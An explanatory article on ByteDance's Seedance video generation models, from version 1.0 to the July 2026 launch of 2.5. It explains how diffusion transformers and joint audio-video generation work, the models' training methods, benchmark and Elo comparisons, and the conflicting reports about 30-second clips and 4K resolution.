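# Seedance 2.5, ByteDance's video generation model

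## How AI video generators work and who makes Seedance

Seedance 2.5 is an AI model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It makes video clips of up to 30 seconds, with sound, from a written description and up to 50 reference files, and it can also edit existing footage. ByteDance announced it on 23 June 2026 and launched it on 31 July. The length of its clips drew much of the attention. According to *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网), most tools then made 5 to 15 seconds at a time, and people who wanted a longer scene had to join separate clips in which faces, lighting and camera style did not match.

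### How a diffusion transformer makes a clip

Most current video generators are diffusion transformers, neural networks that turn random noise into video step by step while relating all parts of the clip to one another. OpenAI's Sora, from 2024, did much to spread the design, and *Ovi* (2025), a paper on a later open model, treats Sora as the first major catalyst for text-to-video work. ByteDance Seed, the company's research team, described networks of this kind in its papers on two earlier versions, *Seedance 1.0* (2025) and *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025). ByteDance Seed's launch post for version 2.5, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), mentions only a joint audio-video architecture that builds on version 2.0, so the newest model may differ from the usual design in ways outsiders cannot see.

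Building a video generator starts with compression, because raw video files are enormous. In a talk published by AI Engineer as *Building Image and Video Generators from Latents to Control* (2026), Sander Dieleman, a research scientist on the Google DeepMind team behind the video model Veo, gives the example of a 30-second 1080p clip at 30 frames a second. That is 900 frames of about two million pixels, each with three colour values, or about 5.6 gigabytes at one byte per value. Engineers first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder compresses the video into a much smaller grid of numbers, called latents, and the decoder rebuilds the video from them. In *Seedance 1.0*, the encoder reduces a block of 4 frames by 16 by 16 pixels from 3,072 colour values to 48 numbers, a 64-fold reduction.

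Ordinary formats such as H.265 also compress video, but they obscure the layout of the picture. The latent grid preserves that layout, so the top left of the grid still corresponds to the top left of the frame, and a network can use this correspondence. Some fine detail is permanently lost, however, and the quality of the decoder's reconstruction limits how sharp and realistic any generated clip can look.

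The generator then learns by undoing damage. During training, engineers mix the latents of a real clip with random noise. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models as World Models*, set out several versions of the method. In the common one known as flow matching, the mixture is

x(t) = t · video + (1 − t) · noise

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean clip). At t = 0.25 the mixture is one quarter video and three quarters noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and a description of the clip, and it predicts the direction that leads from the noise to the video, which is simply video − noise. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction over a very large number of clips and noise levels.

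To make a new clip, the program starts at t = 0 with pure noise and follows the predicted direction. It cannot go the whole way in one step because the same noise could have come from many different clips, and a network that minimises its average error predicts something close to their average, which looks like a blur. So, as Dieleman explains, the program moves a little way toward the blurry estimate, runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result, and repeats. With each pass, fewer clips remain possible. Broad shapes settle first and texture last, because adding noise wipes out a rabbit's whiskers long before its outline, and generation reverses that order.

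This repetition costs money and time, and the cost rises in proportion to the number of passes through the network. Dieleman assumes roughly fifty passes in his illustration. Developers shorten the process by distillation, training a second model to do in one step what the original does in several. A method described by He and colleagues cut the open model Wan from 48 steps to 6 while keeping the quality competitive.

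The transformer keeps the clip consistent. It divides the latent grid into small blocks of space and time, called tokens, and in each layer it uses an operation called attention to calculate how strongly each token should draw on the others. A token in the last second can draw on the singer's face in the first, and vice versa, because the network works on the entire sequence at once rather than frame by frame. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* draws the same contrast. A diffusion model needs many passes to generate a clip, so 凤凰网 is imprecise when it calls a 30-second Seedance clip a single forward pass. Each pass does cover all 30 seconds, however, unlike a method that joins six 5-second clips.

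Long clips take a lot of computation for the same reason. If every token attends to every other, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a 30-second clip has twice as many tokens as a 15-second one but four times as many pairs. Some designs reduce the computation by applying attention in two steps, first among the tokens within each frame and then among tokens at the same position across frames. Doubling the length then only doubles the work within frames, which is usually the larger share.

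The user's instructions come in through encoders. A text encoder, often a language model, turns the prompt into tokens, and the transformer processes these together with the video. To strengthen the prompt's effect, most systems run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference:

guided prediction = u + s · (c − u)

Here u is the prediction without the prompt, c is the prediction with it, and s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the prompt has its ordinary effect, and at s = 3 it moves the prediction three times as far from u. More guidance usually makes each result better and closer to the prompt, but it also makes the results more alike. Dieleman names oversaturated colour as a common sign of too much guidance.

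Video generators process references in a similar way. *In-Context Audio Control of Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) describes a design in which a supplied image goes through an autoencoder and a supplied sound through a speech network, and the transformer receives the results alongside the text and the noise. A photograph specifies a person's appearance far more directly than a written description. Control over camera movement or the timing of events is harder to teach, because most training videos aren't labeled for either. One option is to train on text descriptions first and add the extra controls afterwards.

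When the last step is done, the decoder turns the finished latents back into pixels.

### Sound made with the picture

Meta's Movie Gen, from 2024, generates a silent video from the text and then generates audio to fit it. This is awkward for dialogue, where the mouth has to fit the words, because the picture is complete before the model generates the audio. A model with native audio generates the video and audio together.

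*Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing*, a survey by Sharma, Navuluru and colleagues (2026), says that video and audio have to agree in meaning (what is visible is what is audible) and in time (each sound falls on the frames that show its cause). Its example is the prompt "footsteps on gravel", which determines that there will be a walker and a crunching noise, but not when each foot lands. Separate video and audio models would time the footsteps independently, and the clip would seem broken even if picture and sound were both excellent.

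Joint models achieve this by letting information pass between the streams during denoising. Some put video and audio tokens into one sequence and run a single network over it. More use two parallel networks, one for each stream, connected by attention layers; *Seedance 1.5 pro* has this two-branch design. Audio has far more samples per second than video has frames, so some models also place both on a common time axis to link tokens from the same instant. Separate decoders then turn the latents into picture and sound, as in *Apollo* (2026), a joint model that produces both sets of latents with one network.

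Viewers can judge how well a video's sound matches its picture mostly by the details. When ByteDance evaluated Seedance 1.5 pro, it checked whether lips matched speech and whether sound effects coincided with events on screen. It listed speech from a character whose lips do not move as a common failure.

### Text-to-video, image-to-video and reference-to-video

In text-to-video, the model generates a video from a written prompt alone. One prompt that ByteDance Seed published with Seedance 2.5 describes a singer adjusting her earpiece in a dressing room. She walks down a backstage corridor, where someone hands her a microphone, and goes on stage with her dancers. The camera then pulls out to show the whole arena. The model fills in any details the prompt doesn't specify, which may include her face, the look of the corridor and the colour of the lights.

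In image-to-video, the user also supplies a picture, which becomes the first frame, and describes in text what happens next. A shop could supply a studio photograph of a shoe and ask for a shot that circles it. The clip has to begin with exactly that photograph, and the shoe has to stay the same as the view changes.

In reference-to-video, the user supplies several images, videos or sounds and explains what each is for. None of them has to appear as a frame in the video. ByteDance gives the example of a classical concert built from 18 images: one for the hall, one each for the pianist, the cello, the violin and the lead vocalist, and 13 for the rest of the orchestra, the choir and the audience seating. The user then describes the performance in a text prompt. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips in one request.

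ByteDance also applies the label "R2V" to prompts that edit or continue a supplied video, because the video is an input there too. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article about Seedance 2.0 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, separates these uses. Reference-based generation borrows a subject, a movement or a style for new footage. Editing changes parts of an existing video, and extension makes footage that comes before or after it.

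### Blind votes and the Elo rating

There is no simple way to measure the quality of a generated video, so rankings rely on people's preferences. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis describes its procedure in its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. An evaluator watches two clips that different models made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and picks the one they prefer. The company randomises which clip is on the left and accepts a vote only after both clips have played for at least eight seconds. About one in five matchups is a check with a strong consensus answer, and if an evaluator fails these checks, the company discards all the votes from that session.

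From the votes it calculates a score for every model, using a statistical method (the Bradley-Terry model) that fits all the results at once. It reports the scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Only differences between scores carry meaning:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

The difference is the model's score minus its opponent's. In late October 2026, Seedance 2.5, listed as "Dreamina Seedance 2.5", had 1138 points on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a ranking for image-to-video with sound. Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), a rival Chinese model, had 1000, which Artificial Analysis fixes as the scale's reference point. The difference is 138, and 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.345)) is about 0.69, so evaluators should prefer the Seedance clip in roughly 69 of 100 pairings. A 20-point lead would mean only 53 of 100, and each score on that ranking has an uncertainty of 15 to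 19 points, so small leads deserve little weight.

Artificial Analysis compares 10-second clips in its generation rankings. It ranks text-to-video, image-to-video and editing, but not reference-to-video. Seedance's scores are therefore weak evidence of how well it handles the 30-second clips and large sets of references that ByteDance advertises most.

### ByteDance's teams and apps

The model comes from Seed, ByteDance's AI research team. Seed started in 2023 and has labs in China, Singapore and the United States, according to a copy of its GitHub profile on Ecosyste.ms. The team works on language, speech, vision and computing infrastructure, and supplies models to more than 50 ByteDance applications and services.

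Individuals mostly use Seedance through an app. ByteDance's AI creation app is called Jimeng in China and Dreamina abroad, which is why the name Dreamina appears in the rankings. Doubao is the company's general chatbot in China. TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seedance 2.5 video generation model* (2026) lists Jimeng and the Pro version of Doubao as the first places to offer the model. The video editor CapCut is another outlet for Seedance and had already received version 2.0.

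Companies buy access to the model from ByteDance's cloud businesses, Volcano Engine in China and BytePlus elsewhere. Both charge for use through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The platform that handles these requests is called Ark at Volcano Engine and ModelArk at BytePlus.

On 30 July 2026, the day before the launch, ByteDance merged the product team of Feishu, its workplace software, into Doubao's, and put Tan Dai, the head of Volcano Engine, in charge of selling AI models and cloud services to businesses. The newspaper report on the change, 李's *字节跳动调整AI业务组织，对豆包、飞书与火山引擎进行重组整合* (2026), put annualised revenue from ByteDance's large AI models at $4 billion, based on July usage. That figure covers all its models, with no separate share given for video.

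In November the engineers who build Ark, the platform that serves Seedance, reportedly also moved into Seed, joining the department of the team that trains the model, while sales and delivery to customers stayed with Volcano Engine, according to DoNews' *字节组织架构新调整*. In early December, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly puts CapCut and Dreamina under TikTok executive Zhi Ying* (2026) reported that the consumer video and image creation businesses now answer to an executive in charge of product and operations at TikTok.

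## Seedance 1.0 to 2.0, June 2025 to spring 2026

ByteDance released three versions of Seedance in the year before 2.5. Version 1.0 (June 2025) made silent clips from text or an image, 1.5 pro (December 2025) generated sound with the picture, and 2.0 (February 2026) also accepted video and audio as inputs. ByteDance published a paper on each version. The 1.0 paper explains in detail how the team built the model, the 1.5 pro paper gives an outline, and the 2.0 paper contains little except test results.

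### Training data and captions for Seedance 1.0

ByteDance promoted Seedance 1.0 largely on its ability to produce several shots from one prompt. ByteDance Seed's *Tech Report of Seedance 1.0 Is Now Publicly Available* (2025) describes 10-second videos with two or three cuts. In one sample prompt, a detective enters a dimly lit room, inspects the clues on a table and picks one up, then the shot changes to show him thinking.

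This ability depended on the training data. According to *Seedance 1.0*, the team collected video from "diverse public and licensed repositories", which the paper does not name. Software detected the cuts in long videos and split the videos into clips of at most 12 seconds, each with one shot or several connected ones. Other programs found logos, watermarks and subtitles and cropped the frames to remove them while keeping as much of the picture as possible. Filters then discarded clips that were blurred, shaky or almost motionless, or that contained pornography or explicit violence.

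To remove near-copies, the team converted each clip into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content), grouped clips with similar embeddings and kept only the best one from each group. Finally, it reduced the share of very common subjects and styles and looked for more footage of rare ones.

Every clip then needed a caption, so ByteDance trained a separate model to write long ones in Chinese and English. The captions describe both what changes in a clip, such as actions and camera movements, and what stays the same, such as a character's appearance or the visual style. Users rarely write prompts like that, so a language model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B rewrites each prompt in the style of the training captions before the video generator receives it. Rewriting can change what the user asked for, so the team trained the language model further on pairs of correct and incorrect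 rewrites.

### Layers, shots and starting images

Seedance 1.0, like some other models, applies attention separately within frames and across them. Its spatial layers work within each frame and also process the text. Its temporal layers connect frames, but only within limited windows of the picture, and they don't process the text.

With the compression ByteDance describes, a 5-second clip of 864 by 480 pixels at 24 frames a second becomes about 31 latent frames of 1,620 tokens each, or roughly 50,000 tokens. If every token attended to every other, each layer would calculate about 2.5 billion pairs. A spatial layer, where tokens attend only within their own frame, calculates 31 × 1,620², or about 81 million, roughly a thirtieth as many.

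Attention alone doesn't register order, so each token also carries a code for its position. Video tokens have a position in time, height and width, and text tokens have a place in the same sequence. ByteDance's version of this coding allows text and video to alternate, so in training the team could present a clip as a series of shots in order, each with its own caption. The network processes these shots together, so it can connect the detective's face in the first shot with his face in the next.

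One network handles both text-to-video and image-to-video. Alongside the noisy frames, it receives a second set of frames and a mask that marks which of them the user supplied. With only a text prompt, all the frames in the second set are blank. With a starting image, the first is a clean copy of that image and the rest are blank. Image-to-video made up 20 percent of the initial training and 40 percent of a later phase. For that later phase, the team also wrote short captions that describe only the movement, since the first frame already shows everything else.

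Training began with still images at 256 pixels, then added clips of 3 to 12 seconds at 12 frames a second. The team later raised the resolution to 640 pixels and the frame rate to 24. The main network generates video only at 480p. A second diffusion model, called the refiner, enlarges the video to 720p or 1080p and adds detail.

### Reward models and the first tenfold speed-up

After the main training, ByteDance tuned the model on a small set of high-quality clips with captions that people had checked. The company sorted the clips into several hundred categories of style and motion, trained separate copies of the model on different subsets, and merged the copies into one.

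The next stage used human preferences. Annotators looked at several generated clips and picked the best and worst on one quality at a time, such as motion. The clip they picked as best also had to be at least as good as the worst one on the other qualities. From these choices the team trained three reward models, networks that predict how people would judge a clip:

- The foundational model scores how well the clip matches the prompt and whether bodies and objects keep their structure.
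- The motion model penalises visual errors and rewards movement that is large and lively.
- The aesthetic model scores the look of selected frames.

The team then adjusted the generator to raise the combined score, and repeated the cycle for several rounds, training both the generator and the reward models. ByteDance reports that simply maximising this score worked better than three established methods (DPO, PPO and GRPO), but it published no figures for the comparison. The team gave the refiner the same kind of training.

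Most of the speed-up came from distillation. ByteDance divided the path from noise to video into segments and trained a student model to cover each segment in fewer steps, which made the transformer four times as fast with competitive results. It reduced the number of steps further by aligning the student's noise predictions with the original model's and by training the student against a network that had learned which outputs people prefer. A slimmer decoder halved the time needed to turn latents into pixels. With lower-precision arithmetic and a better division of work among chips, these changes made the whole process more than ten times as fast. A 5-second clip at 1080p took 41.4 seconds to generate on an Nvidia L20.

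On 10 June 2025, Seedance 1.0 ranked first in both of Artificial Analysis' video rankings. It scored 1314 in text-to-video against 1253 for Google's Veo 3 Preview, and 1365 against 1240 in image-to-video. Under the Elo formula, voters would prefer Seedance's clips about 59% and 67% of the time, respectively. Veo 3 could already generate sound, the main thing Seedance lacked, but ByteDance Seed notes that Artificial Analysis muted it for these votes, so the rankings compared only the visuals.

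ByteDance's own experts found a closer contest using SeedVideoBench 1.0, a test with 300 prompts for each task that the company developed with film directors. In image-to-video, they judged Kling 2.1 equal to Seedance in motion quality and Seedance better at following complicated instructions.

### Seedance 1.5 pro adds sound

ByteDance launched Seedance 1.5 pro on 16 December 2025. A joint module connects its video and audio branches. *Seedance 1.5 pro* traces the design to MMDiT, which version 1.0 had already used for text and video. An MMDiT layer has separate weights for each kind of token, because words and pictures are so different, but applies attention to all the tokens together. ByteDance does not disclose the size of the branches or how often they exchange information.

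For the new model, the team selected training clips whose sound matched the picture and extended the captions to describe voices, effects and music. They trained the model jointly on generating video from text and from images, with and without sound. They then used supervised fine-tuning on high-quality clips, followed by human-feedback training with reward models for motion, appearance and audio fidelity. Engineering changes made the human-feedback stage almost three times as fast as before.

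Distillation, lower-precision arithmetic and parallel processing again made generation more than ten times as fast. This figure and the earlier one each compare a finished model with its own unaccelerated form, so they can't be multiplied together, and the new figure doesn't mean that 1.5 pro was ten times as fast as 1.0. The two models' speeds can't be compared directly because ByteDance gives no generation time in seconds for 1.5 pro.

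ByteDance Seed's *Sound and Vision, All in One Take* (2025) says version 1.0 was meant to raise the "performance floor" by making motion stable, and 1.5 pro to raise the "performance ceiling" by making clips more striking. The two aims can conflict. ByteDance had noticed that several leading models produced slow motion, which hides errors but looks lifeless, so it added a vividness score to its test, covering action, camera movement, atmosphere and emotion.

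Seedance 1.5 pro's audio was strongest in Chinese. The model could also produce speech in English, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Indonesian, and in Chinese dialects such as Sichuanese and Cantonese. In one demonstration, a panda complains in Sichuanese that its bamboo is tough. ByteDance's evaluators preferred 1.5 pro to Veo 3.1 for Chinese speech, but found the voices in OpenAI's Sora 2 more emotionally expressive.

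When ByteDance launched version 1.5, it acknowledged problems with singing, conversations among several characters, and stability in complex motion. In its 2026 text-to-video comparison of six models, version 1.5 had the lowest score for motion, 2.39 out of 5, and fewer than half of its clips reached a usable standard. It still ranked second, behind version 2.0, in audio quality and in how well the sound matched the picture.

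### What Seedance 2.0 accepts and produces

ByteDance Seed announced the next version in *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), dated 12 February 2026. The model accepts text and up to 9 images, 3 video clips and 3 audio clips per request. It generates clips of 4 to 15 seconds with stereo sound, natively at 480p or 720p. ByteDance also offered a faster variant, Seedance 2.0 Fast.

One published prompt uses mixed inputs to specify a 15-second short film. The first image is a shooting script with a storyboard for the film to follow, and the next three show the character, the setting and the props. With version 1.5, a user could supply a starting picture but had to describe everything else in words.

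Version 2.0 could also edit existing footage, for example by replacing a character or changing an action. It could continue a video as well. In ByteDance's example, a man on horseback gallops to a flowering tree, breaks off two blossoms and gives them to a woman on another horse. Users could combine these functions, for instance by replacing a person in a video with someone from a photograph. ByteDance required identity verification or legal authorisation for the use of real people's portraits.

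At first, the model was available in China through Doubao, Jimeng and Volcano Engine. In spring 2026, ByteDance added it to the paid version of CapCut in Southeast Asia, Latin America, Africa, the Middle East, Japan, the United States and parts of Europe. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that CapCut blocked input images with real faces or copyrighted characters after a copyright complaint from Hollywood studios. Higgsfield, an outside service, charged $0.30 per second at 720p, or $4.50 for a full 15-second clip.

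ByteDance revealed very little about how Seedance 2.0 works. The company's April report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), mentions a "unified, highly efficient, and large-scale architecture" for joint audio and video, then turns to evaluation. It doesn't include a diagram of the network or describe the training data or reward models. The launch post adds only that the architecture is "sparse", which usually means that each calculation uses only part of the network or only some pairs of tokens, but ByteDance doesn't specify which. DeepLearning.AI lists the architecture, number of parameters, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Seedance 2.0 may well still use the methods behind 1.0, but nobody outside the company can confirm this.

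### SeedVideoBench 2.0

ByteDance's evidence for the quality of Seedance 2.0 comes mainly from its own test, SeedVideoBench 2.0, which it wrote with media professionals. Experts from advertising and game production judged subjective qualities such as aesthetics without knowing which model had made a clip, while software measured more objective ones such as motion stability. For text-to-video and image-to-video, each clip received a score from 1 to 5 on several qualities. ByteDance calls a score of 3 or more "usable" and 4 or more "satisfactory".

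The text-to-video averages were as follows.

| Quality | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 | Seedance 1.5 pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 | 2.69 | 2.73 | 2.39 |
| Following the prompt | 3.43 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| Aesthetics | 3.67 | 3.36 | 2.82 | 2.88 | 3.19 |
| Audio quality | 3.63 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.62 | 2.88 |
| Sound matches picture | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.65 | 2.54 | 2.91 |
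| Following audio instructions | 3.56 | 2.54 | 2.92 | 2.24 | 2.69 |

Seedance 2.0 led on all six measures, by the most in sound and the least in aesthetics. Its lead was larger among high scores. For motion, 67 percent of its clips scored 4 or more, compared with 28 percent for Kling 3.0 and about 7 percent each for Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1, though only about one Seedance clip in ten received a 5. The gap in usable clips was smaller, at 98 percent for Seedance and 83 percent for Kling.

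The size of these leads warrants caution because ByteDance chose the prompts, organised the reviews and published the results. It also used the previous version of the test to guide its model development, an advantage that Google, OpenAI and Kling's owner Kuaishou did not have. The report gives neither the number of reviewers nor a margin of error. Its percentages are consistent with 326 rated clips for Seedance and Kling, 315 for Sora 2 Pro and 289 for Veo 3.1, so the averages may not all cover the same prompts.

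The choice of audio prompts also affects the scores, because four of the 17 categories are specifically Chinese: dialects, group conversation, variety-show voices and opera. Veo 3.1 scored only 1.20 for following instructions about dialect, which lowers its average. But Seedance also led in English, scoring 4.25 for following audio instructions, ahead of Sora 2 Pro at 3.64 and Kling 3.0 at 3.33.

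Rivals scored higher in some narrower categories. Sora 2 Pro did better at following abstract prompts (4.17 to 3.86) and instructions about framing (3.50 to 3.13). The 326 clips average only about 11 for each of the 30 categories, so a few different ratings could reverse such results.

Seedance 2.0 again had the highest averages in image-to-video, but Kling 3.0 was close behind in preserving the supplied picture, scoring 3.18 to Seedance's 3.31. Advanced camera movements were difficult for every model. Seedance and Kling tied at 2.71 for motion in those tests, below ByteDance's own threshold for a usable clip.

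### Weak results with references, editing and extension

The reference-to-video tests are the most relevant to version 2.5, which relies heavily on references. ByteDance compared 2.0 with two Kling models and Vidu Q2 Pro, from the Chinese company ShengShu. For resemblance to the supplied material, Seedance scored 3.03 out of 5 and Kling 3.0 scored 2.37. Seedance 2.0 also supported more kinds of task, including copying a visual effect from one video to another.

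The scores behind this average varied widely by task. Seedance scored 3.35 for resemblance when the reference was a video of a person or object, but 2.37 when users supplied a picture for the appearance and a recording for the voice. Kling scored 2.05 on the second task. When the task was to copy a movement from a video, Seedance followed the movement better than Kling 3 Omni but changed the user's first frame far more, scoring 2.71 for preserving it to Kling's 4.31. ByteDance attributes this to Kling's tendency to leave the first frame nearly unchanged and then produce weaker motion.

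In editing, three models followed instructions almost equally well, with Kling O1 scoring 2.29 and Seedance 2.20 on a scale of 1 to 3. Seedance was better at leaving the rest of the video unchanged. All the models sometimes failed to make an edit or altered parts that should have stayed the same.

Seedance 2.0 was weakest at extending videos. In ByteDance's tests of two versions of the task, it scored 2.88 out of 3 for continuing a story with new footage but 1.93 for extending a video seamlessly, with only 32 percent of its seamless extensions receiving full marks. Veo 3.1 scored 2.78 for seamless extension, and 89 percent of its results received full marks. The conditions were not equal, since Veo could extend only videos it had generated, while Seedance accepted any upload. Still, anyone who wanted a scene longer than 15 seconds had to rely on extension.

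ByteDance's list of remaining faults is fairly long:

- In the picture, bodies and objects sometimes deformed slightly, unusual motions could look implausible, and fine visual noise appeared.
- In the sound, there was occasional distortion and noise, and lips did not always match the speech when several people talked.
- With references and edits, the model had trouble keeping several characters consistent, reproducing text accurately and carrying out complex changes.
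- In continuations, colours shifted and characters went missing or appeared twice.

### Outside votes and academic tests

Seedance 2.0 also ranked among the best models of spring 2026 in public votes, though its lead was smaller than in ByteDance's test. On Arena, a site created by researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, visitors choose between two clips from anonymous models. On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 was first in text-to-video with 1450 points, 79 ahead of Veo 3.1, which corresponds to winning about 61 of 100 pairings between the two. The score was based on 2,702 votes, and Arena marked it as preliminary. In image-to-video, its lead over xAI's Grok Imagine was 29 points, or about 54 wins in 100.

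Seedance ranked first at 720p, while the runner-up in text-to-video ran at 1080p. ByteDance takes this as a sign that viewers care more about its improvements in motion and coherence than about resolution. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, so the votes cannot isolate the effect of resolution.

Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0, which ByteDance's test does not include, appeared in early April and quickly rose to the top of several rankings. On 12 May, Arena (2026) ranked ByteDance first with 1457 points from 22,185 votes, Alibaba second with 1435 and Google third with 1372. ByteDance's 22-point lead over Alibaba means it would win about 53 of 100 pairings between them.

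By June the two models were tied at 1211 points on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, ahead of Kling 3.0 Omni at 1099 and Veo 3.1 at 1094. Seedance 1.5 pro, then six months old, was sixteenth with 1000 points, and the formula predicts that its successor would win about 77 of 100 comparisons against it. These scores cannot be compared with Arena's because the two leaderboards use different baselines.

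When Artificial Analysis voters compared clips without sound, HappyHorse-1.0 was rated 1357 and Seedance 2.0 was rated 1273, a gap equivalent to HappyHorse winning about 62 comparisons in 100. The two tied only when voters could hear the clips. Seedance's sound therefore seems to have made up for a weaker picture, at least on Artificial Analysis's prompts. This fits ByteDance's own test, where Seedance's largest leads were in sound.

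Two academic benchmarks measured narrower abilities. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) tests whether a generator can predict what happens next in a scene. Seedance 2.0 ranked first among the closed commercial models in 89.3 percent of 2,000 recalculations, each using a random sample of the test cases. The order of the others, which included versions of Sora 2, Kling, Wan and Veo but not HappyHorse, was too unstable to report as a strict ranking.

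*CAST-Bench* (2026), published in November, tests whether each sound in a clip comes from the right source, in videos with one to nine shots. Seedance 2.0 scored higher than Alibaba's Wan 2.7 and Kling 3.0 at every number of shots. All three models' scores dropped most between one shot and two, so even a single cut made the task considerably harder.

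## The June 2026 announcement and the July launch of 30-second video

Tan Dai, the head of ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, presented Seedance 2.5 on 23 June 2026 at FORCE, the business's conference in Beijing. Companies were already trying the model in a closed test. Tan expected to release it in early July, but ByteDance released it on 31 July. The release included the 30-second clips and larger set of references that had been announced, but not the 4K video that some news outlets had reported.

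### What ByteDance announced at FORCE

The main change was clip length, as Seedance 2.5 would generate 30 seconds of video at once, up from 15 in Seedance 2.0. *字节豆包Seedance 2.5将在7月初正式发布，单视频生成长度可达30秒*, a short report from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, put the limit of comparable products at 15 to 20 seconds. According to The Decoder's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 breaks the 30-second barrier for AI video generation*, a clip could include scene changes and shifts in tempo without anyone joining pieces together afterwards.

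ByteDance also raised the limit on reference files from 12 to 50. 凤凰网 reported that users would be able to replace the person in a video while keeping the action, camera position and lighting, and to plan shots with plain 3D models. Caixin's *Tech Brief (June 24)* (2026) described the target market as professional filmmaking and commercial advertising.

At the same event, ByteDance previewed a platform for licensed AI remakes of films, with the Hong Kong comedy actor and director Stephen Chow as its first partner. Users could rework famous scenes from his films with official templates, and Tan said users were already making more than 100,000 such videos a day, according to the newspaper 每日经济新闻.

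### Conflicting reports about 4K

News outlets disagreed about Seedance 2.5's resolution from the first day. The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model* described native 4K, meaning that the model generates every frame at that size instead of enlarging a smaller one. It also mentioned 10-bit colour, which allows 1,024 levels for each colour channel instead of the usual 256. Caixin also listed native 4K as a feature of 2.5. But 每日经济新闻 and The Decoder attributed 4K to an upgrade of Seedance 2.0 that ByteDance announced at the same conference, and 凤凰网 attributed it to both models. Some reporters may have merged the two announcements, or ByteDance may have promised 4K for version 2.5 and then postponed it.

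ByteDance's API documentation lists the model's resolutions, which its launch post doesn't mention. rgb.ir's *ByteDance Seedance 2.5*, a reference page for Iranian users, reports that on 12 August the documentation allowed only 480p and 720p for the new model and up to 4K for Seedance 2.0. It reports the same two settings at Runway, an American video company that resells the model. Cloudflare, another outside provider, also lists them. By 28 August, customers could also choose 1080p, according to APIYI's *Seedance 2.5 is live* (2026), a reseller's notice. The 4K version reached Jimeng in November, according to 爱范儿's *即梦 Seedance 2.5 大升级，AI 视频生成终于有了自己的 4K 生产线* (2026).

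For its first weeks on the API, Seedance 2.5 made clips twice as long as its predecessor's, but at a much lower maximum resolution. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so a 30-second clip in 4K has 18 times as many as a 15-second clip in 720p. ByteDance has not given a reason for the lower limit, but it may be cost.

| | Reported on 23 June | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Early July | 31 July in ByteDance's apps, 7 August through the API |
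| Longest single generation | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| References per request | 50 | 50 |
| Highest resolution | 4K in some reports, unstated in others | 720p in the API on 12 August, 1080p by 28 August, 4K in Jimeng in November |
| Following the prompt | 20 percent better, according to The Next Web | No figure in the launch post |

ByteDance did not explain the delay of several weeks either. The model's name in the API, doubao-seedance-2-5-260628, appears to end in a date. If so, ByteDance finalized this version on 28 June, five days after the conference, and further training probably did not cause the delay, though the name alone is weak evidence.

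On launch day the model appeared in Jimeng, in the Pro version of Doubao, and in Coze, ByteDance's platform for building AI agents. 凤凰网科技's *字节Seedance 2.5视频模型API上线，原生支持30秒视频直出* (2026) reported that the API opened a week later.

### Why 30 seconds is harder than 15

ByteDance has not said how it doubled the video length. The difficulties below follow from how video generators generally work, and the figures are based on the compression ByteDance published for Seedance 1.0.

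The first difficulty with longer clips is the computation they require. The design platform Kittl lists Seedance 2.5 at 24 frames a second, so 15 seconds is 360 frames and 30 seconds is 720. If it compresses video as version 1.0 did, a 15-second clip at 480p becomes about 147,000 tokens and a 30-second clip about 293,000. With full attention, the number of token pairs in each layer rises almost fourfold, from about 22 billion to 86 billion. Generating two separate 15-second clips would only double the number of pairs.

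Total computation grows by less than a factor of four, because other parts of the network process each token separately and their work only doubles. In a layer like version 1.0's spatial layers, the number of token pairs also only doubles, from about 239 million to 475 million. ByteDance called Seedance 2.0's architecture "sparse", so version 2.5 may well avoid much of the computation that full attention requires, but the company hasn't confirmed this.

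Faces and lighting can also drift. If a model directly connects only nearby frames, the face at second 30 depends on the face at second 1 through a long chain of frames, and small differences can add up. Lighting is even harder to get right because it often should change. When a character walks from a bright room into a dark corridor, her skin has to look darker while her features stay the same.

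A longer clip is also more likely to contain a visible fault. If each second had an independent 2 percent chance of containing one, a 15-second clip would be free of faults about 74 percent of the time, and a 30-second clip about 55 percent. The developer would have to halve the rate of faults per second to bring the 30-second clip back to 74 percent. Each failed 30-second clip also wastes twice as much video as a failed 15-second one.

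Training data may be another obstacle. ByteDance trained Seedance 1.0 on clips of at most 12 seconds. A model can learn from such clips how a person stands up or how one shot follows another, but rarely how a scene develops over 30 seconds. Longer clips also need captions that describe more events in the right order. ByteDance has not disclosed how long the training clips for version 2.5 were.

### From the dressing room to the stage

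ByteDance Seed illustrates the extra length with its clip of the singer on her way to the stage. The prompt asks for one continuous take from a camera that moves with her, and the action has four parts:

1. The camera passes through a gap in a red curtain into the warmly lit dressing room. The singer has her back to it, and a staff member reminds her that it is time to go on.
2. She turns round and begins to sing. The camera leads her down the dim corridor, where she meets her dancers and receives the microphone.
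3. She and the dancers walk onto the stage. The camera circles behind them, and the screens, spotlights, haze and reflective floor come into view.
4. The camera pulls out to the cheering crowd.

The prompt doesn't include timings, so the length of each part depends on the model. The four parts of the 30-second video average 7.5 seconds each. If the dressing room scene runs long, there is little time left for the concert at the end.

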